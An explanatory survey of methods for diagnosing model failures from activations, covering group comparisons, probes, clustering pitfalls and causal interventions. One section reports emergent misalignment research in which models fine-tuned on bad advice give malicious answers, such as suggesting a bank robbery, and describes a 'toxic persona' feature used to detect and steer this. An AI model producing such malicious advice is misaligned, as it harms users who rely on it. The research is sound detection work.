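Another model wrote descriptions of the features from video clips. A judge model then tested each description by using it alone to predict which new clips would activate the feature. The average AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the judge received a different feature's description. Some descriptions were poor, and one scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues treat the features as markers of success or failure, not causes.

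### Before and after training on bad answers

Group comparisons can also run the same inputs through two versions of a model. Researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training a model on 6,000 bad answers about a single subject, such as health or law (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

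Researchers gave a model the same 44 questions before and after training and measured how much each feature's average activity changed. Because the questions were the same, differences between them could not explain the result. The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased, then tested the top 1,000 by steering.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vector at every token. Wang and colleagues looked for features whose direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers when added, and made the badly trained models less malicious when subtracted. Strong steering can turn any answer into nonsense, so they limited incoherent answers to 10%. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects.

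The most effective of these features, called "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally questionable characters in the model's training texts. Several others responded to sarcasm. A proposed explanation is that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and further training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond the subject of the further training.

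Among the ten features that steered behaviour most strongly, the toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activity, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. An analyst who read only the labels of the few features with the largest increases would have missed all ten.

The toxic persona feature also became more active before the model visibly misbehaved. Its activity had already risen when 5% of the training answers were bad, but the model gave no malicious answers in the test at that level. Malicious answers appeared at 25% when the training data was health advice and at 75% when it was code.

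Wang and colleagues note that this case was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the training was short and narrow. As a partial test of a harder case, they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but the researchers would have had to recognise them from their labels.

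Training a model on health advice changes its activations even if the advice is good. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares a model trained on bad answers with one trained on good answers about the same subject, which cancels the changes caused by the subject. It also excludes the fixed instructions at the start of each prompt when averaging activations.

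*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the proposed explanation more directly by extracting persona directions before any bad training and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions. The results support the view that bad training uses something already present in the model.

### Why some models rank 9.11 above 9.8

Many language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce investigated this error in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using automatically written descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the model. The descriptions of many of the neurons involved mentioned Bible verses or the September 11 attacks. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so either association could favour the wrong answer. Suppressing such neurons led the model to answer correctly.

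*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) found that the error in this model also depends on the prompt's layout. The model was always wrong when the question used a "Q: … A:" format and always right in a plainer one. Both prompts contained the same two numbers, so associations with verses or dates cannot explain the error on their own.

In the tenth layer, the two formats shared 80% of the active sparse autoencoder features, but two features that responded to the question format were about 1.5 and 1.6 times as active when the model failed. Sandoval then copied the output of that layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, from the successful format into the failing one. This corrected the answer every time, and copying in the other direction produced the error.

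The evidence covers very few numbers. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but always with the same question and with random variation switched off. Only two of the five pairs of numbers tested produced the error in the question format, and the repair worked on one of them.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions at each reasoning step, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They recorded the activation vector just before each new step and measured how far the vector had moved since the previous step.

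| Part of the solution | Average distance, correct | Average distance, incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to final answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect solutions began alike and diverged towards the end. A classifier that used the late steps predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.83 across layers, compared with 0.63 for the first two steps. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that, in a model trained for reasoning, the difference is clearest near the end of a solution, while in an ordinary model it is small.

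Solution length is a confounder because harder problems tend to need longer solutions. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) warns that activations can look less organised on hard problems just because the solutions have more steps, and it corrects for length before comparing them. Sun and colleagues found that the number of steps alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.65. Their features still reached 0.85 when solution lengths were balanced, so length was not the main reason the features worked.

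Other experiments have found activations that predict errors much earlier in the response. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), three models' activations over the first 20% of a response predicted errors with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.88, nearly as high as for the full response. Each model answered 86 questions three times, and for most questions all three answers were right or all three were wrong. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising difficult questions, even if nothing had yet gone wrong in the reasoning. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would show whether the classifier detects faulty reasoning or only difficult questions.

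A warning during reasoning is useful only if someone can act on it. Sun and colleagues made the model add another step to solutions that looked likely to fail, which corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions they had flagged but made 14 correct ones wrong. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports a larger benefit on tasks with several exchanges. Failing runs tended to reverse direction or settle too early, and extra reasoning at those moments raised success on one benchmark from 24.1% to 39.6%.

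### Whether an error signal carries over to other data

Researchers check whether an error signal is general by training a probe on one data set and testing it on another without retraining it. Orgad and colleagues did this with ten data sets. The probes usually did better than chance, but rarely better than a simple measure of the model's confidence in its answer. They did transfer between some tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts.

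Later results also vary widely. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes meant to detect unsupported claims in text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) begins with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GSM8K, fixed format | Same format | 0.87 |
| | | Harder mathematics | 0.73 |
| | | Questions on many subjects | 0.64 |
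| | | GSM8K, free format | 0.60 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval, question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
| | | HaluEval, dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| | | HaluEval, summaries | 0.64–0.70 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | Science, common sense and fact checking | 0.39–0.66 |
| | | HaluEval | 0.18–0.47 |

Classifiers and probes can do poorly on new data even when it shares a topic with their training data. Sun and colleagues' classifier did worst on the same kind of school problem it was trained on, when the model could choose its own format. Probes trained on RAGTruth, which includes summaries, did poorly on the summaries in HaluEval.

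An AUC of 0.18 means the probe ranks a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order 82% of the time. The activations may still contain a strong signal. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached an AUC of 0.99, but its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the TruthfulQA probe. Orgad and colleagues counted reversed rankings as successful transfer. This inflates their scores because an analyst without labels for the new data would not know to reverse the probe.

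Whether a probe classifies negated statements correctly can depend on the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements classified them as true or false almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but the probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost always wrong about negated statements. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well. The early layers may respond to whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, before the word "not" has affected the activations.

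How well probes transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. On new data sets, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the baseline on average.

Some signals do carry over to other kinds of problems. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes transferred well in both directions between GSM8K and much harder olympiad problems. Probes trained on number comparisons had earlier distinguished true from false Spanish translations with 97% accuracy, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether shared wording could explain this. A classifier given only the wording scored 49%, so the probes must have used something else.

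Training a probe on several data sets at once can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on one of several types of truth work well on the others but fail to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophantic lies, performed well on each. This approach requires labelled examples of each kind of failure, which an analyst looking for an unknown fault does not have.

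## How can the choice of groups bias the conclusion?

The way an analyst forms the groups can produce an error signal that fails on new data. Groups nearly always differ in more than the property that defines them, and a comparison of average activations combines all of these differences. The diagnosis can therefore be wrong even when the averages are accurate and the difference between them is highly significant.

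### Groups with different mixtures of inputs

Suppose a network recognises objects in street scenes, and an analyst compares one neuron's average activation on correctly classified and misclassified images.

| | Correct images | Errors | Errors minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at night | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Average by day | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Share of images taken at night | 20% | 80% | |
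| Average over all images | 0.36 | 0.74 | +0.38 |

Over all images, the neuron is about twice as active on errors (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74) as on correct images (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36). Yet it is slightly less active on errors both at night and by day. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because the neuron responds mainly to darkness and most of the errors are night scenes. The extra night scenes among the errors add 0.48 to the difference (60 percentage points times a gap of 0.8 in activation between night and day), which outweighs the −0.10 that remains when the light is the same.

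One remedy is to stratify, by comparing errors with correct images separately in each condition. To get a single figure, the analyst can average the differences, using the same weights for both groups. Another remedy is matching, in which the analyst picks correct images with the same mix of conditions as the errors. For 100 errors, 80 of them at night, that means 80 correct night scenes and 20 correct day scenes. The matched correct images average 0.84, so the difference is again −0.10. Stratifying uses all the data, whereas matching discards most of the correct images but leaves two groups that the analyst can compare in any way, including by their full distributions.

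Both remedies work only for properties that someone has recorded. They also need a lot of data, since ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations, and 100 errors would leave most of those combinations empty. A regression model, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed, can handle more properties, but its simplest form assumes that their effects add together.

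Matching the groups on a factor also hides that factor's contribution to the errors. If a network gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong, and fails on 31% of night scenes but only 3% of day scenes, darkness is clearly part of the problem. A comparison matched on light can't reveal this, because it shows only what separates failures from successes in the same light, so the unmatched comparison is worth reporting too. Matching on something the fault affects, such as the network's confidence, can remove the difference the analyst is looking for.

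### The choice of reference

A centred profile shows whether a group is above or below a reference average, so it depends on which inputs make up that average. Suppose a data set contains three kinds of vehicle. The last three columns show one neuron's centred activation for three choices of reference.

| Group | Images | Average activation | All images (1.14) | Equal weight per group (3.00) | Equal weight, no ambulances (1.50) |
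|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 900 | 1.0 | −0.14 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Trucks | 90 | 2.0 | +0.86 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Ambulances | 10 | 6.0 | +4.86 | +3.0 | – |

Trucks can be above or below average depending on the reference, even though their activations never change. If the reference is the average over all images, cars make up 90% of it and therefore look normal almost by definition. If each group has equal weight, the ten ambulances make up a third of the reference. If the neuron's standard deviation among ambulances is 2, their average has a standard error of 0.63, and a third of that error enters the centred value of every other group.

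Adding a group changes every centred profile because it moves the reference. If *k* groups have an average profile *m* and the new group has the profile *p*, the reference moves by (*p* − *m*)/(*k* + 1). Adding the ambulances moves it by (6 − 1.5)/3 = 1.5, so the centred values for cars and trucks both fall by 1.5. A group whose profile is far from the existing average moves the reference most, even if the group has nothing to do with the errors under study.

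Splitting a group also changes how much its members count in a reference that weights all groups equally. According to Krug, the face data set FairFace labels race in either four broad categories or seven finer ones, which divide "Asian" into "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian". These faces make up a quarter of the reference's weight with the broad labels and two sevenths with the finer ones.

The difference between two groups does not depend on the reference, so trucks exceed cars by 1.0 in all three columns. An analyst can therefore base conclusions on differences between pairs of groups and use centred profiles mainly for display. If a reference is necessary, it should suit the question. For a study of failures on trucks, for example, correctly classified trucks are a better reference than an average over all vehicles.

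### Groups that are too broad

If a subgroup makes up a share *q* of a group and its average activation differs from that of the other members by *δ*, it shifts the group's average by *qδ*. For example, if 10 of 200 errors have an unusual cause that raises a neuron's activation by 3, the average over all the errors rises by only 0.15, which is easy to overlook.

Accuracy figures can hide subgroups in the same way. One of Krug's networks was 83.6% accurate at classifying pictures of clothing. It correctly classified 99.3% of sandals, 94.8% of ankle boots and 68.1% of sneakers. An analyst who combined these classes into "shoes" would find 87.4% accuracy, above the network's average, and might look for faults elsewhere. An activation profile of all misclassified shoes would mostly describe sneakers, which account for 319 of the 378 errors.

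Grouping by one attribute at a time can hide a pattern completely. For example, a neuron's activation might average 2 for older women and younger men, and 0 for younger women and older men. If the four groups are equally large, the average is 1 for women, men, older people and younger people, so the difference appears only when age and gender are combined. Krug and colleagues could not have detected such a pattern in their study of face images, because they examined one attribute at a time.

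However, groups that combine several attributes soon become too small. FairFace has nine age groups, seven race categories and two genders, which gives 126 combinations. If its 10,955 validation images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 87. A classifier with a 5% error rate would make about four errors in each, too few for a stable profile.

A practical compromise is to start with broad groups and divide those whose activations vary widely or form separate clusters. The analyst should then check each division on new inputs, because someone who tries enough divisions will find a striking one by chance.

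### Groups defined by the network's answer

Sorting inputs into correct and wrong groups guarantees some differences in activation. This is easiest to show for a network with two classes, A and B, whose last layer is linear. Let *h* be the activation vector of the last hidden layer. The network computes a score for each class by multiplying *h* by that class's weights and adding a constant. It answers A when the difference between the scores is positive:

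*w* · *h* + *b* > 0,

where *w* is the weights for A minus the weights for B, and *b* is the difference between the constants. The vector *w* is called the readout direction.

Among images whose true class is A, every correctly classified image has *w* · *h* above −*b*, and every misclassified one has it at or below −*b*. The averages of the two groups must therefore lie on opposite sides of the threshold and differ along *w*. This is true for any weights, even random ones in a network that has learned nothing.

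The difference can also be very large. Suppose a network with random weights gets half of the A images wrong, and *w* · *h* is normally distributed around the threshold. The correct images then average 0.8 standard deviations above the threshold and the wrong ones 0.8 below. The standard deviation within each group is 0.6 of the original, so Cohen's *d* is about 2.6, more than three times the conventional cutoff for a large effect. An analyst who reports that the failures have low activity in neurons that favour A has only restated that the network answered B.

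We can look for something more informative by removing the readout direction before comparing the groups. In this small example, *w* is [1, −1] and *b* is 0.

| | Activation vectors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images of A | [3, 1] and [2, 1] | [2.5, 1.0] |
| Misclassified images of A | [1, 2] and [0, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Difference | | [2.0, −0.5] |
| Part along the readout direction | | [1.25, −1.25] |
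| Remainder | | [0.75, 0.75] |

The remainder means that both neurons are, on balance, more active for correct images. Raising both activations equally would not change the answer, so the way the groups are defined does not guarantee this difference. The difference could reflect a property of the images, such as brightness. But it still depends partly on the grouping, because other patterns of activity often rise and fall with *w* · *h*.

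The analyst can also group by predicted class. All images classified as A lie on the same side of the threshold, whether or not A is correct, so this grouping does not by itself make the activations of the correct and wrong groups differ. The earlier comparison of correct and false drusen predictions used this grouping.

The same argument applies to a language model's choice between two possible next tokens, and to networks with more classes if the analyst compares correctly classified A images with A images mistaken for B. In earlier layers, the correct and wrong groups cannot have identical sets of activations, because the network computes its answer from these activations, but there is usually no single direction along which the groups' averages must differ. A difference in averages in an earlier layer is therefore more informative, especially if it is larger than in a copy of the network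 with random weights.

### Testing groups on the data that formed them

An analysis is circular if it uses the same data to select something and to test it, and the selection favours the result of the test. Neuroscientists call this double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed how badly it can mislead. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From one brain region, they selected the voxels (small cubes of tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

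| What the classifier had to identify | Voxels selected using all scans | Voxels selected without the test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Judgement the person was making | Above 90% | Chance |
| Either of these, with random numbers in place of the scans | Similarly high | Chance |

The classifier appeared to work on random numbers because the voxel selection had used both halves of the data. The selection kept voxels that happened to show the same meaningless pattern in both halves, so dividing the data afterwards could not remove the bias.

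Circularity also affects tests in regions with real effects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five. Voxels with readings that were high by chance in A were more likely to be selected, which inflated the average for A.

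An analyst of neural networks could make the same mistake by selecting neurons that are more active for failures behind mesh than for ordinary successes, then using the same images to test whether these neurons respond more to mesh than to fog. The selection favours neurons that happen to be highly active for those particular mesh images, which biases the test towards finding a stronger response to mesh.

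Such mistakes were common in brain research. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging studies published in five leading journals in 2008. They found that 42% contained at least one circular analysis and another 14% gave too little information to tell. Some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all of these studies were wrong.

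A trained probe is an extreme case of selection, because it adjusts a weight for every neuron. A linear probe can almost always perfectly separate 60 activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, however the analyst labels them. Separating 40 mesh failures from 20 mesh successes in the probe's own training data is therefore no evidence that the two groups differ.

Grouping by a result that varies by chance can also make a change seem to have an effect when it had none. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons after a treatment, then divide the neurons by their earlier activity. The neurons with low initial activity appear to have become more active, but some were low only by chance and would have risen without treatment. The same can happen with a language model that has a 50%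 chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any run. If an engineer collects the roughly 50 failures, changes the model and reruns only those questions, about half will be right even if the change did nothing. Rerunning the unchanged model on the same questions would reveal this, because it would also get about half right.

### Why clusters almost always pass a significance test

Clustering puts inputs with similar activations together, so a test on the same activations is almost certain to find a difference between clusters. Suppose one neuron's activations for 100 inputs follow a single bell curve, with no real groups. A clustering method set to find two clusters will split the inputs near the middle of the curve. The two halves differ by a *d* of about 2.6, as with the random network above. With 50 inputs in each half, *t* is about 13 and the *p*-value is practically zero.

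Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, confirmed this in simulations. They generated 2,000 data sets of 100 points each from a single distribution, divided each set into three clusters and tested whether two randomly chosen clusters had different means. A standard test produced false positives far too often.

Gao and colleagues showed that the test is still biased when one half of the data is used to form the clusters and the other half to test them. Suppose the first half gives the rule that inputs with activations above zero belong to cluster 1. To test the clusters on the second half, the analyst has to assign the new inputs by the same rule, which again puts high activations in one cluster and low activations in the other. The test then compares the same activations that were used to sort the new inputs.

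Splitting the data works when the groups are based on something other than the activations being tested, such as labels or errors. The analyst can select promising neurons using half of the failures and successes, then test them on the other half. Cross-validation makes better use of a small data set by repeating the split several times, but the analyst has to redo the selection for each split without the test inputs. Related inputs, such as frames from one video, should stay on the same side of the split. Splitting leaves less data for each step. With 40 failures, only 20 remain for the test, which makes the standard error of their average about 1.4 times as large.

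New data can also show whether a cluster is useful for diagnosis. If the analyst assigns new inputs to clusters by their activations, without looking at labels or errors, the error rate measured in each cluster is a fair estimate of its true rate. If the network gets 30% of a large set of new inputs wrong in one cluster and 5% wrong elsewhere, it has a real weakness there, even if activations vary continuously across the cluster's boundary. The analyst can also cluster inputs by a different model's embeddings and then compare the activations of the network under study across those clusters. This avoids the circularity as long as the clustering does not also use the network's answers.

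To test whether the clusters' activations really differ, Gao and colleagues adapted selective inference, an approach that statisticians had already developed for other problems, such as regression. An ordinary test compares the observed difference with all the differences that chance could produce. Their test compares it only with those that would have led to the same clusters. It works as follows:

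1. Measure the distance between the averages of two clusters.
2. Move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their averages, and find the distances at which the clustering method would still return the same clusters.
3. Calculate how often chance would produce a distance at least as large as the observed one, counting only the distances found in step 2.

In one of their examples, the observed distance is 4, and the method finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test is then whether 4 is unusually large among distances of at least 2.8, which is a much stricter standard than being unusually large among all distances.

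*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the approach to *k*-means and applies it to handwritten digits, among other data. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) develops a version that tests one measurement at a time, which is closer to testing whether a particular neuron differs between two clusters.

The basic version of Gao and colleagues' test assumes that the inputs are independent and that each measurement follows a bell curve around its mean, with a known spread. Many neurons output exactly zero for most inputs, so their activations do not follow a bell curve. If the spread is unknown, overestimating it keeps false positives under control but makes real differences harder to detect. A simpler check is to generate artificial activations with the same averages and covariances but no clusters,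 and run the whole analysis on them. If the analysis finds clusters that look as distinct as the original ones, the original clusters are not convincing evidence of separate groups.

### How the comparison set changes a neuron's meaning

Even a correctly tested difference depends on which data the analyst has sampled. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with the language model BERT. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in its last layer, a common way to work out what a neuron represents. For neuron 221, the answer changed with the source of the sentences:

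| Source | What the most activating sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Asking about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | Historical events, with a date at the start |
| Novels | A character taking out or handing over an object |

An analyst with only the Quora questions would have had good reason to call it a neuron for song titles.

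To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held the most activating ones or a random selection. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
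| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions in activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern among the sentences that activate a neuron most is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, so the most activating sentences from different sources may have little in common. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so a few sentences from the far end of any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found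 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single source of text, this was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, but it was true in all four sources for only 1.9%. Most of the apparent relationships were therefore specific to one or a few kinds of text.

Testing an interpretation on several data sets separately is more reliable than testing it on all of them combined, because the highest activations in the combined data may all come from one set. This problem arises in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote one particular next word. Its prompts come from a large mixture of sources, with at least two represented in each set of prompts, which makes consistent behaviour more meaningful. But the paper acknowledges that a neuron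 might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. Image analysis has the same limitation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that an atlas can show only activations that occur in the sampled pictures.

A neuron that separates failures from successes in one data set may respond to something unrelated in another. If a neuron separates them on questions about songs, the analyst should check whether it also does so on other kinds of text before describing it as a general sign of error.

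### Features for reasoning or for vocabulary

The comparison group matters as much as the group of interest. Researchers looking for sparse autoencoder features that represent reasoning often compare worked solutions with ordinary text. This comparison can select features that respond only to words such as "wait", which are more common in worked solutions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026) tested how often this happens. Its main experiments used three language models and two collections of reasoning text, one of mathematics problems and one of general questions. The comparison group was a sample of general text, mostly from the web. For each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, the researchers selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d*.

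They first inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature into the ordinary text, typically three words or word pieces in a passage of 64 tokens. This doesn't turn the passage into reasoning, so a feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond. But between 45% and 90% of the selected features became significantly more active, with a *d* of at least 0.2. For 23% to 66%, the effect was large, with a *d* of at least 0.8.

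The activations for one of the models show how much of the original difference the inserted words can explain.

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary, with inserted words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

The inserted words account for 94% of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text when measured by the mean, but only 36% when measured by the median. The words clearly matter, but a few very high activations may exaggerate their importance for a typical passage.

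The next test covered 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, proposed what each feature might detect and tried to prove that the feature did not detect reasoning. In up to ten rounds, it wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and it reworded reasoning text to make the feature inactive without changing the meaning. None of the features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to planning phrases such as "I need to figure out" or to formal openings such as "We are given".

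The study gives a theoretical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such phrases. Their training penalises activity, which tends to remove small contributions. Suppose the penalty reduces every contribution by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. A recurring phrase that contributes 1.0 in a single direction keeps 0.8. Reasoning can take many forms, so its contribution may be spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. The squared contributions add up to 1 in both cases, but the penalty removes the reasoning's contribution entirely.

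These results are strong evidence that a feature should not be labelled "reasoning" just because it separates two collections of text. They are weaker evidence that the models have no internal representation of reasoning, because a feature that responds to both reasoning and a phrase would fail the final test. The study also does not rule out that reasoning may depend on many features together. In a small experiment, strengthening each of three top features did not improve one model's accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions, and usually lowered it. The researchers do not treat this as decisive, because changing a model's vocabulary can affect its accuracy without changing how it reasons.

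Changing the reasoning collection also changed which features ranked highest. In six combinations of model and layer, mathematics problems and general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. An analyst who used just one collection would therefore have attributed reasoning to largely different features depending on which one they chose.

The best protection is a comparison group that matches the group of interest as closely as possible except in the property under study. In a study of reasoning, the comparison text should cover the same subjects and contain the same typical phrases as the reasoning text. In a study of errors, the comparison group could consist of successful attempts at the same questions. If no such group exists, the analyst can create one by adding the suspected cue to the successes or removing it from the failures, then check whether the difference in activations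 remains.

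## Does the activity that marks a failing group cause the failure?

Even well-matched groups show only that some activity accompanies the failures. Suppose a neuron in the bird classifier is more active on the mesh pictures the network gets wrong than on those it gets right. There are three possible explanations:

- **Cause.** The neuron responds to the mesh, and its activity pushes the output towards the wrong species.
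- **By-product.** The neuron responds to something that accompanies the failures, such as dim light, but has no effect on the answer.
- **Consequence.** An earlier layer has already mistaken the heron for a stork, and the neuron responds to that mistake.

Activity that results from a fault can also help cause the final error. If the "stork" neuron passes the mistake on to the output, switching off the neuron may correct the answer even though the fault began earlier.

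More observations can't always separate these explanations. Suppose two neurons have the same activation on every natural input, but the output depends only on the second. Both correlate equally with the output, but changing the first has no effect. Guo and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate a general problem, which is that natural inputs show the output only for the combinations of activations they produce. If an intervention creates a new combination, differences between groups do not determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

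In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the sparse autoencoder feature ranked first on a statistical measure of importance barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked the example after seeing their main results, but the pattern was common.

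Across four models, when removing a feature changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. Linear probes were right in 17–35%. The probes read only the last token, so they often predicted no change for features that were active earlier, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Using gradients to choose which features to test by intervention therefore takes little computation and is usually accurate about direction.

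### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | What the analyst does | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the activity to zero or to a reference average | The answer depends on that activity |
| Patching | Copies activity from a successful run into a failing one, or the reverse | The copied activity can carry the difference between the runs |
| Steering | Adds or subtracts a direction, such as the failure mean minus the success mean | Moving the activations that way can produce or correct the error |

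Ablation and steering can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose a network fails whenever either of two neurons has an activation above 1. Both have activations of 2 on failures and 0 on successes. Ablating one neuron does not correct the failures, because the other is still at 2. Raising either neuron to 2 on a successful input makes the network fail. An analyst who tried only single ablations would wrongly conclude that neither neuron causes the failures.

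Patching works best when the two inputs are nearly identical, because the copied activity then differs in few respects. In Sandoval's experiment with 9.11 and 9.8, the two inputs differed only in the layout of the question.

The success of steering along the difference between group means depends on how much the groups overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better on data sets where the groups were well separated along this direction, relative to their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the size of the mean difference alone did not predict success. The results are compatible because a large difference can come with an even larger spread. When the groups overlap, failed steering is therefore weak evidence against the direction having a causal role.

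### The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of GPT-2 small, a strong correlate of failure suggested the wrong explanation. The model had to name the person who receives an object. The feature most strongly linked to its failures, with an effect size of 2.93, had a label about cryptographic keys. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the model might be confusing ordinary keys with cryptographic ones, disrupting its choice of name.

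The prompts used eight objects, including a book, a drink and "the keys". Splitting the results by object showed where the failures were.

| Object | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Any of the other seven | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |
| All | 300 | 61 | 20.3% |

The feature was active on 42 failed prompts and 3 successful ones, the same counts as for "the keys". It therefore marked the presence of a word, whether or not the model failed. A classifier using only this feature predicted failure with an AUC of 0.839, and checking each prompt for the word "keys" would give 0.838.

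Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the feature's contribution at every token and ran the 45 prompts again. If the feature had been necessary for the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change.

They also tested whether the sparse autoencoder had isolated anything that the model's ordinary activations did not already show.

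| Information used to predict failure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked feature | 0.839 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| 768 raw activations | 0.929 |

The top 100 features did no better than the raw activations, even though the way they were selected favored them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the features on all 300 prompts before cross-validation, so the selection used the test prompts. The comparison shows that the features added no predictive power, but it doesn't test whether any of them caused the failures.

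They then repeated the audit on prompts generated from five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but the feature ranked first only in the original run. This change in rank doesn't count strongly against the feature, because the features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, with effect sizes from 2.78 to 2.90. Probably several features respond to the same word, and small differences between samples determine which ranks first.

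Without the "keys" prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5, and the largest effect size fell to about 1.40. Part of the drop comes from having only 19 failures left, which makes real differences harder to detect. Still, most of the original contrast between failures and successes came from the word "keys".

After these checks, there is still good evidence that using "the keys" instead of another object makes this model fail much more often. A program picked the names, places and objects at random, so comparing the objects is close to an experiment on the input. But the claim that the "cryptographic keys" feature causes those failures did not hold up.

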